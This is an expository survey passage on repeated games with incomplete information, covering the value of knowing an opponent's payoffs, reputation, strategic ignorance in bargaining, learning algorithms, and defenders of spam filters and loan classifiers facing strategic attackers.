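$$\mathrm{cav}\,u(p)\ \le\ v_T(p)\ \le\ \mathrm{cav}\,u(p)+\frac{2M\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

In the prize game at even odds, the value is 1/2 with one round and 3/8 with two, and it never rises as the game gets longer. It is at most 0.35 with 100 rounds and at most 0.26 with 10,000.

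Column can hold Row to this amount without knowing Row's strategy. It tracks what Row's average payoff so far would be in game A and in game B, and steers both averages toward fixed targets. In the prize game at even odds, both targets are 1/4. If Row has played Top against Left so often that its average in game A would be above 1/4, Column plays Right, which gives Row nothing in A. David Blackwell developed the general technique, called approachability, which also yields learning rules closely related to the no-swap-regret algorithms of earlier sections. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (Perchet, 2018) extends it to a player who receives only random signals about the opponent's moves.

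### Row's knowledge and Column's ignorance

A comparison of Row's long-run averages under different assumptions separates the value of its own knowledge from the value of Column's ignorance.

| | Neither knows the game | Only Row knows | Both know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize game | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Penalty game | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-column game | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the prize game, Row's knowledge is worth nothing in the long run, and Row keeps its 1/4 because Column doesn't know the game. In the penalty game, Row's knowledge is worth 1/4 a round, and Row would be no worse off if Column had it too. Row's gain in the three-column game depends on both Row's knowledge and Column's ignorance. So a player can keep its information advantage without earning more from it in the long run. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* explains that in games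 where u(p) is zero whatever the odds, Row's total winnings may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average falls to zero.

The theorem largely holds under several changes to the model. *Repeated Games with Lack of Information and SR players* proves that Row gets the same amount whether it faces one patient opponent or a new short-lived one every round, as long as all of them see the past moves. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, consider players who care about something other than an average, such as an investor who also dislikes fluctuating profits. If no finite stretch of play affects the final payoff, Row can still guarantee exactly cav u(p), and it needs to reveal information only once, at the start. However, Column may need to know Row's strategy to hold Row to cav u(p),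 because in some of these games no single strategy of Column's works against every strategy Row could use.

The hidden game may also change over time, so that what Column has learned goes out of date. In *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, Shaiderman (2025) studies games that change at random from round to round according to fixed probabilities. Even here, a Row that cares more about the future never gets a higher average, provided the odds at the start match the long-run odds. Shaiderman also notes that the same concave function gives the best strategy in persuasion problems, such as when a prosecutor who knows whether a suspect is guilty chooses how much to reveal to a judge.

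Finding Row's best strategy in a particular game is harder than stating the formula. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) observed that theorists had described optimal strategies for four decades, but no one had studied algorithms to find them. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* computes strategies for games with a fixed number of rounds by linear programming. It keeps the programs smaller by ignoring Column's past moves, which carry no information about which game is being played because Column doesn't know.

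### Games that are not zero-sum

When the players' interests partly coincide, Row may want Column to know something about the game. Renault describes equilibria in which Row conveys this by using its opening moves as a code. The two then follow an agreed sequence of actions, and each punishes the other for departing from it. Every repeated game with one fully informed player has an equilibrium of this kind, though a proof covering any number of possible games came only in 1995.

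Such a plan works only if Row has no reason to send a false message. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* shows that two conditions describe the equilibrium payoffs when the players are patient. Each player must get at least what it could secure for itself, and no type of Row may gain by mimicking another. Column can therefore learn from Row only what Row is willing to reveal.

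Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask what this means for players who use learning algorithms. Row knows which game nature has drawn, and Column has at best an imperfect signal. Each player chooses an algorithm, a rule that selects its strategy in every round based on everything it has seen so far. Two algorithms are in equilibrium if neither player could raise its long-run average payoff by switching to another. Each player's benchmark is its Stackelberg value, which is what it would earn if it knew the game and could commit to a strategy, averaged over the possible games.

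Their positive theorem is that, for any distribution, there is an equilibrium in which Row earns its Stackelberg value in every game that nature might draw. Row plays its best commitment for the true game in every round, adjusted slightly so that Column strictly prefers the response Row wants. Column uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, which requires it to see only its own payoffs.

Neither side can gain by changing its strategy. Column can't do better against a fixed strategy than its best response, which its algorithm learns to play nearly all the time. Deng and colleagues showed that Row can't earn more than its Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner. The proof assumes that neither player has a weakly dominated action. With standard algorithms, Row's total shortfall over T rounds is of order T^(3/4), so cutting the average shortfall to a tenth takes a game 10,000 times longer.

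### Why Column may never catch up

The negative theorem is that in some games, no equilibrium gives Column its benchmark, no matter how many rounds the players play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this with a pair of equally likely games. When Column has no signal, the payoffs are as follows, with Row's listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Game A, Top | 16, 1 | 16, −32 |
| Game A, Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
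| Game B, Top | 1, 1 | 0, −32 |
| Game B, Bottom | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

Column's own payoffs are the same in both games, so Column can't use them to work out which game it is playing. If it knew the game and could commit, it would choose Left in game A, where Row plays Top regardless, and get 1. In game B it would choose Right, Row would respond with Bottom, which gives Row 0.1 instead of 0, and Column would get 2. Column's benchmark is the average, 1.5.

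In game B, however, Row would much rather have Column play Left, because Top and Left give Row 1. Row can get Column to do this by playing Top every round, as it would in game A. Column could test Row by playing Right to see whether Row switches to Bottom. Row loses only 0.1 by sticking with Top in such a round, while Column gets −32.

The same reasoning rules out every equilibrium that would give Column 1.5. In game A Row must play Top almost all the time, because Top gives it 16 whatever Column does, and Column would lose too much if it played Right against Top more than occasionally. Row can therefore earn nearly 1 a round in game B by copying its behaviour from game A. An equilibrium must give Row at least that much, so Bottom and Right, the outcome Column wants, can occur only rarely. Column's long-run average, including any losses from playing Right in game A, can't be above 1.

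A partly informed Column is harder to fool, because its signal still points to game B when Row acts as if the game were A. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues counter this by increasing the game's gains and losses. For example, a signal that reveals the game with probability 0.9 and is otherwise a random draw is correct 95% of the time. For that signal, their construction replaces the payoff of 16 with 304 and the loss of 32 with a loss of 608. For any signal short of certainty, they can build a game that keeps Column below its benchmark by making these amounts large enough.

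A small disadvantage does not cause a large loss in every game. In the construction, the game is chosen after the signal's accuracy is set. With the payoffs in the table, a Column whose signal is right 99% of the time could follow it, playing Left when it indicates game A and Right when it indicates game B. If Row responds well to this, Column averages 1.33, most of the way from 1 to 1.5. A nearly informed player remains far behind only where acting on a mistaken belief causes extremely large losses.

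### Learning the game without profiting from it

Column can get far less than its benchmark even when it finds out which game it is in. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show this by adding a near-copy of one of Row's actions and a near-copy of one of Column's to the two games. Row's best commitment then leads Column to a different response in each game. In the equilibrium where Row plays that commitment, Column's algorithm settles on the right response, so Column can tell from its own behaviour which game it is in. The negative theorem still applies to the altered games.

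This is because Column learns about the game from Row's play. Row plays openly in this equilibrium because Column merely responds to that play. If Column instead used an algorithm that waited until it knew the game and then played Right in game B, Row would switch to an algorithm that hid the game, and Column could not tell when to play Right.

Information from elsewhere doesn't have this weakness, because Row can't cut it off by changing its behaviour. Suppose a third party sends Column signals whose accuracy approaches certainty and doesn't depend on how Row plays. Column can then play its best commitment for whichever game the latest signal indicates, while Row uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this is an equilibrium and that Column earns its Stackelberg value in every game. If the signals' accuracy levels off short of certainty, the negative theorem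 applies again. For a player in Column's position, a source that the opponent can't influence may therefore be worth more than a much longer record of the opponent's behaviour.

The clear division between the players disappears if Row isn't fully informed either. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues find that, for any two imperfect signals and for either player, there is a distribution of games in which that player can't reach its benchmark in any equilibrium. They need only the pair of games above. Row can overtake a better-informed Column, as in the first section's example, because its payoff from playing Top once reveals the game. If the roles are reversed, Column can overtake Row. The result depends on who learns faster from its own payoffs, which is determined by the games and not by the quality of the players' initial signals.

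When each side has private knowledge, a zero-sum game may have no long-run value, and then there is no single figure for what either player's knowledge is worth. In one of Renault's examples, the most Row can guarantee itself in the long run is −1/4, but the lowest payoff Column can hold Row to is 0.

### How this fits with successful learning

These results are compatible with the success of the query algorithms and the methods for playing against no-regret learners, which often let an uninformed leader reach its Stackelberg value. Those methods assume a follower who thinks only about the current round, or one who sticks to a learning rule whether or not it would gain by changing. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead require each player's algorithm to be a best response to the other's. They criticize the earlier work because the learner's success may come from the opponent's lack of foresight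 rather than the quality of the learning method.

Albert and colleagues object that a worst case is weak evidence about ordinary ones. In most of the random games described in the previous section, their leader could profit from learning. This can be true alongside Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' finding because the two papers use different standards. Albert and colleagues count learning as a success if it beats the best fixed commitment, while Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask whether the uninformed player can do as well as if it had known the game from the start. A learner could easily beat the best fixed commitment and still do worse than a player who knew the game from the start.

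The positive theorem for Row is also limited, because it shows that a good equilibrium exists but not that the players will reach it. In the game with Up and Down from the first section, Row's Stackelberg value is 3.5. But if Row always plays Up and Column always plays Left, neither can gain by switching to another algorithm, and Row gets only 2 a round. Knowing Column's payoffs doesn't help Row escape this equilibrium, because Column's algorithm plays Left whatever Row does.

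Sensible choices of algorithm also don't necessarily lead to an equilibrium. Brown and colleagues proved that two no-swap-regret algorithms can't be in equilibrium with each other unless the game has a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, which Matching Pennies lacks. A buyer who uses a mean-based algorithm, a common type, can lose nearly all the gains from trade to a seller who exploits it, and would then do better with a different algorithm. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to show that in some games no equilibrium contains a mean-based algorithm. They also note that it may be computationally hard for players to check whether their algorithms are in equilibrium.

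The negative theorem is stronger in that it covers every equilibrium, but it applies only to some games. It doesn't show how common those games are or how much an uninformed player typically loses.

### Gaining from a reputation

So far Row has used Column's ignorance to hide which game they are in. A player can also gain by convincing its opponents that it has payoffs it doesn't have. In the game with Up and Down, Row gets 3 if it plays Down and Column responds with Right. But if Column is sure of Row's payoffs, it won't believe a mere promise to play Down.

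A little doubt about Row's payoffs is enough to change this. Suppose Row faces a new Column every round, and each Column has seen all the earlier rounds. Each Column also starts with a 1% suspicion that Row is a committed type, whose payoffs make it play Down every time. An ordinary Row can imitate that type.

A Column plays Left only if it thinks the probability of Down is at most one half. If Row plays Down in that round, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that Row is the committed type. After six such rounds, that probability has risen from 1% to at least 64%, and every later Column plays Right. Row therefore gets 1 in at most six rounds and 3 in all the rest. Over 100 rounds, Row averages at least 2.88, compared with 2 from Up and Left. If the initial probability were one in a million, Row would get 1 in at most 19 rounds.

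Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove the general result. If opponents give any positive probability to a type that always plays the long-run player's best single action to commit to, a sufficiently patient long-run player gets close to its payoff from that commitment, or more, in every Nash equilibrium. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, writes this payoff as

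$$u_1^*=\max_{a_1}\ \min_{y\in \mathrm{BR}_2(a_1)}U_1(a_1,y)$$

where a₁ is a single action of the long-run player and the opponent breaks ties against it. In the game with Up and Down it is 3, not the 3.5 that Row could get by committing to a mixed strategy.

This theorem covers every equilibrium, so it gives a firmer prediction than Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' result for Row. The prediction would be much vaguer without the doubt about Row's payoffs. Manea notes that when everyone knows the game, a patient long-run player may end up with any of a wide range of payoffs. A small chance that this player is a committed type rules out the low payoffs in that range.

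This works only if Column doesn't know Row's payoffs and Row knows Column's. Without that knowledge, Row can't work out that it would benefit from a reputation for playing Down. In a zero-sum game a reputation would not help, because no commitment earns more than the maximin payoff.

It also matters that the opponents are short-lived. Each Column in the example responds to what it expects in the current round and has no reason to resist Row for the sake of later ones. *Some asymptotic results in discounted repeated games of one-sided incomplete information* finds that even slight uncertainty can sharply change the possible outcomes if the informed player is far more patient than the other. When both are equally patient, a wide range of outcomes is generally possible again. A firm with thousands of occasional customers can therefore profit from a reputation more easily than a firm that bargains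 with the same large buyer every year.

Opponents also have to be able to see the behaviour the reputation is based on. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024) lists firms' reputations for quality among the main applications of these models. If a firm chooses its quality only after a customer orders, and customers are too suspicious to order, nobody sees what the firm would have delivered. Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee is therefore weaker in such cases.

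## When knowing the other's payoffs does not help or does harm

Secretly knowing the other side's payoffs can't hurt a rational player, because the player can always ignore the knowledge and the other side behaves the same way in either case. But if the other side knows or suspects that the player is informed, it may change its behaviour, and the player can end up worse off than it would have been without the knowledge.

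### A shop that knows too much

Suppose a buyer has to spend 1 to visit a shop, and only learns there whether the good is worth 10 or 6 to it, with equal probability. A seller who can't see the value does best to charge 6, because the buyer will always accept that price, while a price of 10 would sell only half the time and earn 5 on average. At a price of 6, the buyer gains either 4 or nothing, an average of 2. That leaves an expected gain of 1 after the cost of the visit, so the buyer comes.

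A seller who can see how much the buyer values the product will charge that full amount. A buyer who knows this expects to lose the cost of the visit, so it stays away and the seller earns nothing.

| What the seller sees | What the buyer believes the seller sees | Seller's average earnings | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 6 | 1 |
| The value | Nothing | 8 | −1 |
| The value | The value | 0 | 0 |
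| Nothing | The value | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that the buyer's belief that the seller sees the value is what harms the seller, whether or not the belief is true. If the buyer puts probability s on the seller seeing the value, the buyer expects to gain 2(1 − s) − 1 from a visit, and so visits as long as s is below one half. Seeing the value then earns the seller an extra 2. If s is above one half, the buyer stays away, and the seller loses the 6 it would have earned from an unsuspecting buyer.

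The seller could avoid this loss if it could commit in advance to a maximum price. With a cap of 7.90, it would charge 7.90 when the good is worth 10 and 6 when it is worth 6. The buyer would then expect to gain 0.05 and would visit, and the seller would average 6.95. Knowing the other side's payoffs never hurt the leaders in earlier sections because they committed first. Without a commitment, this seller names its price only after the buyer has paid for the visit.

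The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that governments face a similar problem. One part of a government wants accurate income figures for its statistics, while another wants them to collect taxes. To get the information at all, the government has to guarantee that the statisticians will withhold it from the tax office.

### Ignorance as a bargaining position

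In bargaining, a player may do better by being unable to learn the other's payoffs. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argues that weakness is often an advantage, because a party who can't give way leaves the other to choose between conceding and having no deal.

In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes a binding bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet changes his payoffs so that paying $19,000 would leave him $4,000 worse off than walking away. A seller who learns of the bet therefore has to settle for $16,000 or lose the sale.

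Now suppose the seller can't learn of the bet and keeps asking for $19,000. If the buyer knows this, he has no reason to make the bet, because he would lose either the house or $5,000. He pays $19,000 and still gains $1,000. The seller who can learn of changes in the buyer's payoffs gets $3,000 less than the seller who can't.

The buyer has to know that the seller won't hear of the bet. If he wrongly expects the seller to hear of it, he will make the bet, the seller will hold out for $19,000, and the sale will fall through. Schelling suggests that soldiers from outside a region may similarly be better at stopping a riot because they are less likely to understand the crowd's threats, and that they should behave in a way that makes this obvious.

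Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011, *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*) tested the idea on 592 participants. A proposer offered one of two options, and a responder either accepted it or rejected it, which left both with nothing. Option A always paid the proposer more. A coin toss decided whether A was also better for the responder or much worse, in which case it paid the proposer €6 and the responder €1. The responder always knew which case applied. The table shows how many responders were willing to accept A when it was bad for them.

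| What the proposer knew about the responder's payoffs | Accepted A |
|---|---|
| Was told them automatically | 11 of 16 |
| Had no way to find out | 15 of 16 |
| Chose to find out | 14 of 35 |
| Chose not to find out | 7 of 12 |
| Tried to find out and succeeded (a 50% chance) | 8 of 20 |
| Didn't know, and may or may not have tried | 21 of 31 |

At the acceptance rates in the first two rows, offering A earns a proposer about €4.13 on average if the proposer knows that A is bad for the responder, and €5.63 if the proposer has no way to know. Responders apparently punished proposers who knew the offer was mean more readily than those who might have meant well. Even choosing not to know seemed to help, especially when responders couldn't tell that the proposer had chosen. However, the groups were small, and these differences in acceptance are at best weakly significant.

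Older experiments, which Conrads and Irlenbusch review, had mixed results. In 1960 Siegel and Fouraker had a buyer who knew both payoff tables bargain with a seller who knew only their own. The sellers tended to do better, though not significantly, perhaps because they asked for more without knowing what was realistic. In 1982, however, Roth and Murnighan found that informed bargainers exploited their advantage by making lower offers to people who didn't know how much there was to divide. Klempt and Pull (2009), in *Generosity, Greed and Gambling*, also found that informed proposers made greedy offers look fair. Ignorance may help a player who makes demands but hurt one who has to judge whether an offer is fair, which would reconcile these results.

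### Why private knowledge is safe in zero-sum games

Schelling noted that ignorance can't be an advantage of this kind in a zero-sum game. Dreef and Borm (2003) prove a general version in *On the Role of Chance Moves and Information in Two-Person Games*. If chance selects one of several zero-sum games, learning which one was selected never lowers the game's value to a player, even if the opponent knows the player has learned it.

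In their example, nature picks game A or game B with equal probability. The numbers are Row's payoffs.

| | Left in A | Right in A | Left in B | Right in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Bottom | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

If neither player knows whether the game is A or B, only the average payoffs matter. Top is then better for Row whatever Column does, Column responds with Right, and Row gets 2.5. If Row secretly learns which game it is, Column still plays Right, and Row can earn 3.5 on average by playing Bottom in A and Top in B.

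If Column knows that Row is informed, it no longer plays Right every time, and Row's value is about 2.79. Row gets this by playing Top every time in B and five times out of seven in A. Column's awareness removes most of Row's gain, but it can't push Row below 2.5, because Row can guarantee at least that much by always playing Top. In any zero-sum game, an uninformed player's value is an amount it can guarantee against every response, and it can still guarantee that amount after learning something. The seller in the shop had no such guarantee, because its 6 depended on the buyer choosing to come.

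The theorem covers only private knowledge. If both players learn the game, Row's value falls to about 2.14, less than when neither knew it. Row's own knowledge still helps in that case, since Row would get only 1.86 if Column alone knew. A player therefore has reason to be wary of a source that might also inform its opponent.

### When more information is worse information

This seems to contradict *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015), which proves that in almost every game, including zero-sum games, some small change to a player's signals gives the player more information and lowers its expected payoff.

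This can happen because Bertschinger and colleagues usually measure information in bits, by how much a signal reduces uncertainty on average, and allow any change to the signal's error rates. Even a person deciding alone can lose from such a change. In one of their examples, a person chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that pays 1 in a good state and −2 in an equally likely bad state. The table compares two alarms for the good state, for a person who gambles only when the alarm sounds.

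| | Sounds in the good state | Sounds in the bad state | Information in bits | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious alarm | 50% | 0% | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Eager alarm | 100% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The eager alarm gives more information, but it makes the more harmful mistake. The person could do worse by replacing the cautious alarm with the eager one, but not by listening to both. Dreef and Borm's theorem and a classic result by the statistician David Blackwell are about information added to what a player already has, so they don't conflict with Bertschinger and colleagues' result. A new estimate of an attacker's payoffs can therefore be more accurate overall and still lead a defender to worse decisions, if its errors fall on the targets that matter most.

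In games that aren't zero-sum, extra information can hurt the player who gets it, because the other player reacts to it. Bertschinger and colleagues give the example of two competing firms choosing how much to produce. In a version with two actions each, both firms get 4 if they choose at the same time. If the second firm can see the first firm's choice, the first firm produces more because it knows the second will have to adjust. The first firm then gets 5 and the second gets 2. The second firm would do better if it couldn't see its rival's output and the rival knew this.

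When one firm sees the other's move imperfectly, both firms may prefer more noise. This can't happen in a game where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, because any change that helps one player hurts the other.

### Shared interests

When two players want exactly the same thing, an informed player cannot gain at the other's expense. Dreef and Borm's example shows this if Column also wants to maximize Row's payoff. When neither player knows whether the game is A or B, they do best by playing Top and Left, for an average payoff of 3.5. If only Row knows, Column can play Left while Row plays Top in A and Bottom in B, which raises the average to 4.5. If only Column knows, Row can play Top while Column plays Left in A and Right in B, for an average of 5.

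Both players gain equally from the knowledge here, whoever has it. The informed player also has no reason to keep it secret. If Row alone knows the game, telling Column raises the average from 4.5 to 5. One can therefore test a supposed information advantage by asking what the informed player would lose by sharing what it knows. If it would lose nothing, the knowledge is not an advantage over the other player, though it may still be worth having.

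### Informed people against learning programs

Even where knowing the other's payoffs could help, people may not use the knowledge well. In *Does it Pay to Know More in Games of Incomplete Information?*, Nikolaychuk (2012) had 124 people play three games against computer programs, for 50 rounds each. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 3, and after each round the players saw only their own payoff. In the baseline version, neither side knew the payoff matrix, and the program used a simple learning rule that favoured actions that had earned high payoffs. In another version, the person faced the same program but knew both sides' payoffs from the start.

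The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes. In the stag hunt, each player gets 2 if both take a risk, a player who takes it alone gets nothing, and a player who plays safe always gets 1. In the battle of the sexes, the players want to coordinate, but each prefers a different way of doing so. The table shows how average payoffs per round changed when the person knew the matrix.

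| | Informed person | Uninformed program |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.18 |
| Stag hunt | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Battle of the sexes | +0.24 | +0.03 (not significant) |

In the prisoner's dilemma, informed people defected more often, but the program soon adjusted, so they hurt it without gaining much. In the stag hunt, they led the program to the better outcome, and it gained more than they did. They had a clear advantage only in the battle of the sexes, where they could keep playing their preferred action until the program did the same.

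The informed players missed some of the gain through their own choices. They would have earned more against the same program by always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma or always taking the risk in the stag hunt. Nikolaychuk suggests that some of them tried in vain to establish cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and gave up too early in the stag hunt.

Other participants knew nothing and faced an informed program. One program took into account what each of its actions would have earned, and people did no worse against it than in the baseline. Against another that also modeled how its opponent was learning, people's average payoff in the battle of the sexes fell by 0.82 a round, though the program gained almost nothing compared with the baseline program. Modeling the opponent's learning therefore seems to have mattered more than knowing the payoffs.

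The experiment provides little evidence about the problem in the shop, because a suspicious person might have reacted to the opponent being informed and the simple program did not.

### Losing to an opponent who sees no payoffs

A player who knows the whole game can even lose nearly every round to one who knows nothing about it. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) studies repeated zero-sum games like rock-paper-scissors. Both players have the same actions, each round is a win, a loss or a tie, and every action beats at least one action and loses to at least one other. The informed player knows which action beats which, while the uninformed player sees its opponent's moves but never learns who won.

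Suppose the informed player always plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's last move. The uninformed player can then use it as a teacher:

1. It plays rock, paper and scissors once each, followed by any fourth move.
2. The informed player's next moves reveal that paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors.
3. From the fifth round on, the uninformed player knows which move its opponent will make next, and which move beats that one, so it wins every time.

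Blum and Dutz work out similar methods for other habits. The table gives the maximum number of rounds that the uninformed player can fail to win, however long the game lasts.

| Informed player's habit | With 3 actions | With 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the opponent's last move | 4 | 11 |
| Beats the opponent's least-used move, as if it were overdue | 8 | 29 |
| Repeats a winning move, and otherwise switches to the next in a fixed order | 13 | 181 |

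The third habit resembles how people play rock-paper-scissors in experiments. A player who always chooses the action with the best record against all past moves can also lose nearly every round of a long game, but the number of rounds needed to exploit this habit may grow exponentially with the number of actions.

These methods require the uninformed player to know its opponent's habit, or at least a list of possible habits, and the habit must involve no randomness. Some habits reveal too little. For example, an opponent who always plays rock gives no clue about what beats rock. The list may also be too broad to tell two games apart, because an opponent who always plays the worst reply to the last move in ordinary rock-paper-scissors looks the same as one who always plays the best reply in a version with wins and losses reversed.

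In these games, the informed player can guarantee an average of zero by randomizing according to its maximin strategy, but it may not be able to earn more. Blum and Dutz describe an earlier algorithm, Copycat, by Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz, which also sees no payoffs. Copycat plays rock against paper about as often as it plays paper against rock, and does the same for every other pair of actions. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the payoffs from each pair cancel out, so the average approaches zero however well the informed player plays.

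Simple imitation can work almost as well in some games that aren't zero-sum. *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) considers a player in symmetric two-action games who copies its opponent's action whenever the opponent has earned more. Even an opponent who plans perfectly can earn more than this imitator in at most one round.

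## Attackers and defenders of machine learning systems

A spam filter or a program that screens loan applications makes decisions about people who may want to change those decisions. Its developers train it on past cases and put it into use, and spammers and applicants then adapt to it. The defender is therefore a leader whose commitment is the trained model, and the attacker is the follower. (An attacker in this sense may be an ordinary applicant who wants a loan.)

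The attacker usually knows more about the defender's payoffs than the defender knows about the attacker's. Anyone can guess that an email provider wants to stop spam without losing real mail, and many companies publish what they want their models to do. The provider knows much less about what a spammer earns from a delivered message or spends to rewrite one. It may not even know what kind of goal an attacker has. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, mention making money, damaging a reputation and causing deaths as possible goals.

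### What "white-box" refers to

Knowing what a model is for is different from having access to it. Security researchers classify attacks by how much access the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs but knows nothing about the training data or the algorithm. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial access, for example to the training data but not the finished model.

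None of these terms refers to payoffs. Someone attacking a bank's loan model may or may not know what the bank earns from a loan, whether the attack is white-box or black-box.

A white-box attacker sees the defender's model and, like any follower who sees the leader's commitment, can respond well without knowing the defender's payoffs. An attacker who can't see the model has to predict it, and knowing the defender's payoffs helps with that. The defender moves first and has no similar substitute for knowing the attacker's payoffs.

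Rios Insua and colleagues trained a simple neural network that read 99% of handwritten digits correctly. A white-box attack, which relies on full access to the model, reduced this to 62% while leaving the digits readable to people. The researchers think attackers other than insiders almost never have such complete knowledge, although an attacker who moves second has time to study how a system behaves. But if developers publish a model's weights, everyone has white-box access to it.

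### The cost of gaming a threshold

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules applied to people who can change the information the rules use. In a simple case, a bank accepts applicants whose score is above a threshold. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, and raising the score by one unit subtracts c without making the applicant any more likely to repay. An applicant will therefore raise their score by up to 1/c if that is enough to pass.

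Suppose the bank wants to accept everyone whose true score is at least 6. If it knows that c is 2, it expects applicants to raise their scores by up to 0.5, so it sets the threshold at 6.5. Applicants with a true score of at least 6 can reach 6.5 and the others can't, so the bank accepts exactly the people it wanted.

If the bank has the wrong cost, it makes mistakes. The last column of the table assumes 100 applicants for each point of score.

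| Cost the bank assumes | True cost | Threshold | Lowest true score that passes | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 50 accepted |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 6.5 | 50 refused |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

In general, if the intended standard is s and the bank assumes a cost of ĉ, the standard it actually applies is

$$s+\frac{1}{\hat c}-\frac{1}{c}$$

If costs of 1 and 2 are equally likely and the bank can't tell which is true, any threshold between 6.5 and 7 leads to 25 wrong decisions on average. Learning the cost would therefore let the bank avoid an average of 25 wrong decisions.

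Knowing the cost lets the bank sort applicants correctly, but some deserving applicants still have to spend to raise their scores. When c is 2, the 50 deserving applicants with scores between 6 and 6.5 spend an average of 0.5 each to reach a threshold that the bank sets that high only because others would cheat.

The bank also has a problem if applicants' costs differ. If half of them have a cost of 1 and half a cost of 2, any threshold between 6.5 and 7 leads to 25 wrong decisions, even if the bank knows about this split, because it doesn't know which applicant has which cost. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) finds that such errors are unavoidable if groups have different costs and the decision-maker has to publish one rule for all of them.

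A small mistake about costs can also do much more harm than it does in the table. Suppose half the applicants have a true score of 5.99 and half have 6.01. The bank assumes a cost of 2, but the true cost is 1.9, so applicants can add about 0.53 instead of 0.5. Everyone passes, so half the bank's decisions are wrong.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that a small error in the defender's cost estimate can do great harm in a broad class of problems with many features. For any two different costs, however close, they construct a population that the defender could sort perfectly if it knew which cost was true, but where a rule that is perfect for one cost does no better than guessing under the other. They chose a worst-case population, so the result doesn't show that small errors usually do this much harm. It does mean that a defender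 can't rely on a nearly correct cost estimate without knowing how many people are close to the threshold.

Their remedy is to list all plausible costs and choose the rule with the best worst case, as some of the earlier methods for security games do with attackers' payoffs. If the bank knows only that the cost is between 1 and 2, it should set the threshold at 6.75. With applicants spread evenly, it then makes at most 25 wrong decisions for any cost in that range. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend this for cases such as public policy, where a defender may be unable to try several rules and see how people respond.

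The defender's own rule may also change the cost of gaming. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies firms that are unsure how today's decisions will affect that cost later. Lax oversight, for example, can lower it. A bank that measured c accurately last year might have the wrong figure this year because the threshold it chose changed c.

### From known payoffs to probabilities

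The early models of attacks on classifiers assumed that the defender knew the attacker's payoffs. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a spammer who gains 20 for each message that gets past a filter and loses 1 for each word added to disguise it. Like the loan applicants, the spammer makes changes only if they will succeed and the gain exceeds the loss. A defender who knows these numbers can work out which innocent-looking messages might be disguised spam.

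The table shows the results for a collection with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones.

| | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, original spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, disguised spam | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that knows the spammer's payoffs, disguised spam | 93 | 0 |

The informed filter missed no more spam than the ordinary one had missed before the attack. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages, because it was designed on the assumption that a spammer would rarely send an obvious spam message unaltered. Its advantage was smaller when the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new ones. In that case it missed 164 spam messages, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

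These results show what accurate knowledge of payoffs could be worth, because the simulated spammer had exactly the payoffs the filter assumed. The spammer also believed it was facing an ordinary filter. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that each side is unlikely to know the other's payoffs in practice, but think each could make a rough guess. They leave the effect of wrong guesses to future work.

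They also let both sides keep adapting to each other, and in the word-adding version the results never settled. Words that got spam through in one round counted against it in the next. The spammer then dropped those words, and they later became useful again.

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) model the filter as a Stackelberg leader. Many earlier models had treated the conflict as zero-sum. Brückner and Scheffer argue that this is often too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants to maximize profit, which isn't the same as making the filter perform as badly as possible.

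Their model requires the filter to know the sender's costs. They had no data on these costs, so they weighted every message equally in their experiments. They trained filters on the oldest messages in four email collections and tested them on later ones. The table counts the tests in which their most successful filter did significantly better or worse than another method.

| Compared with | Better | Worse |
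|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, which ignores the sender's response | 57 | 5 |
| A Stackelberg filter that assumes the sender wants to maximize its errors | 48 | 9 |
| A model in which filter and sender move at once | 16 | 14 |

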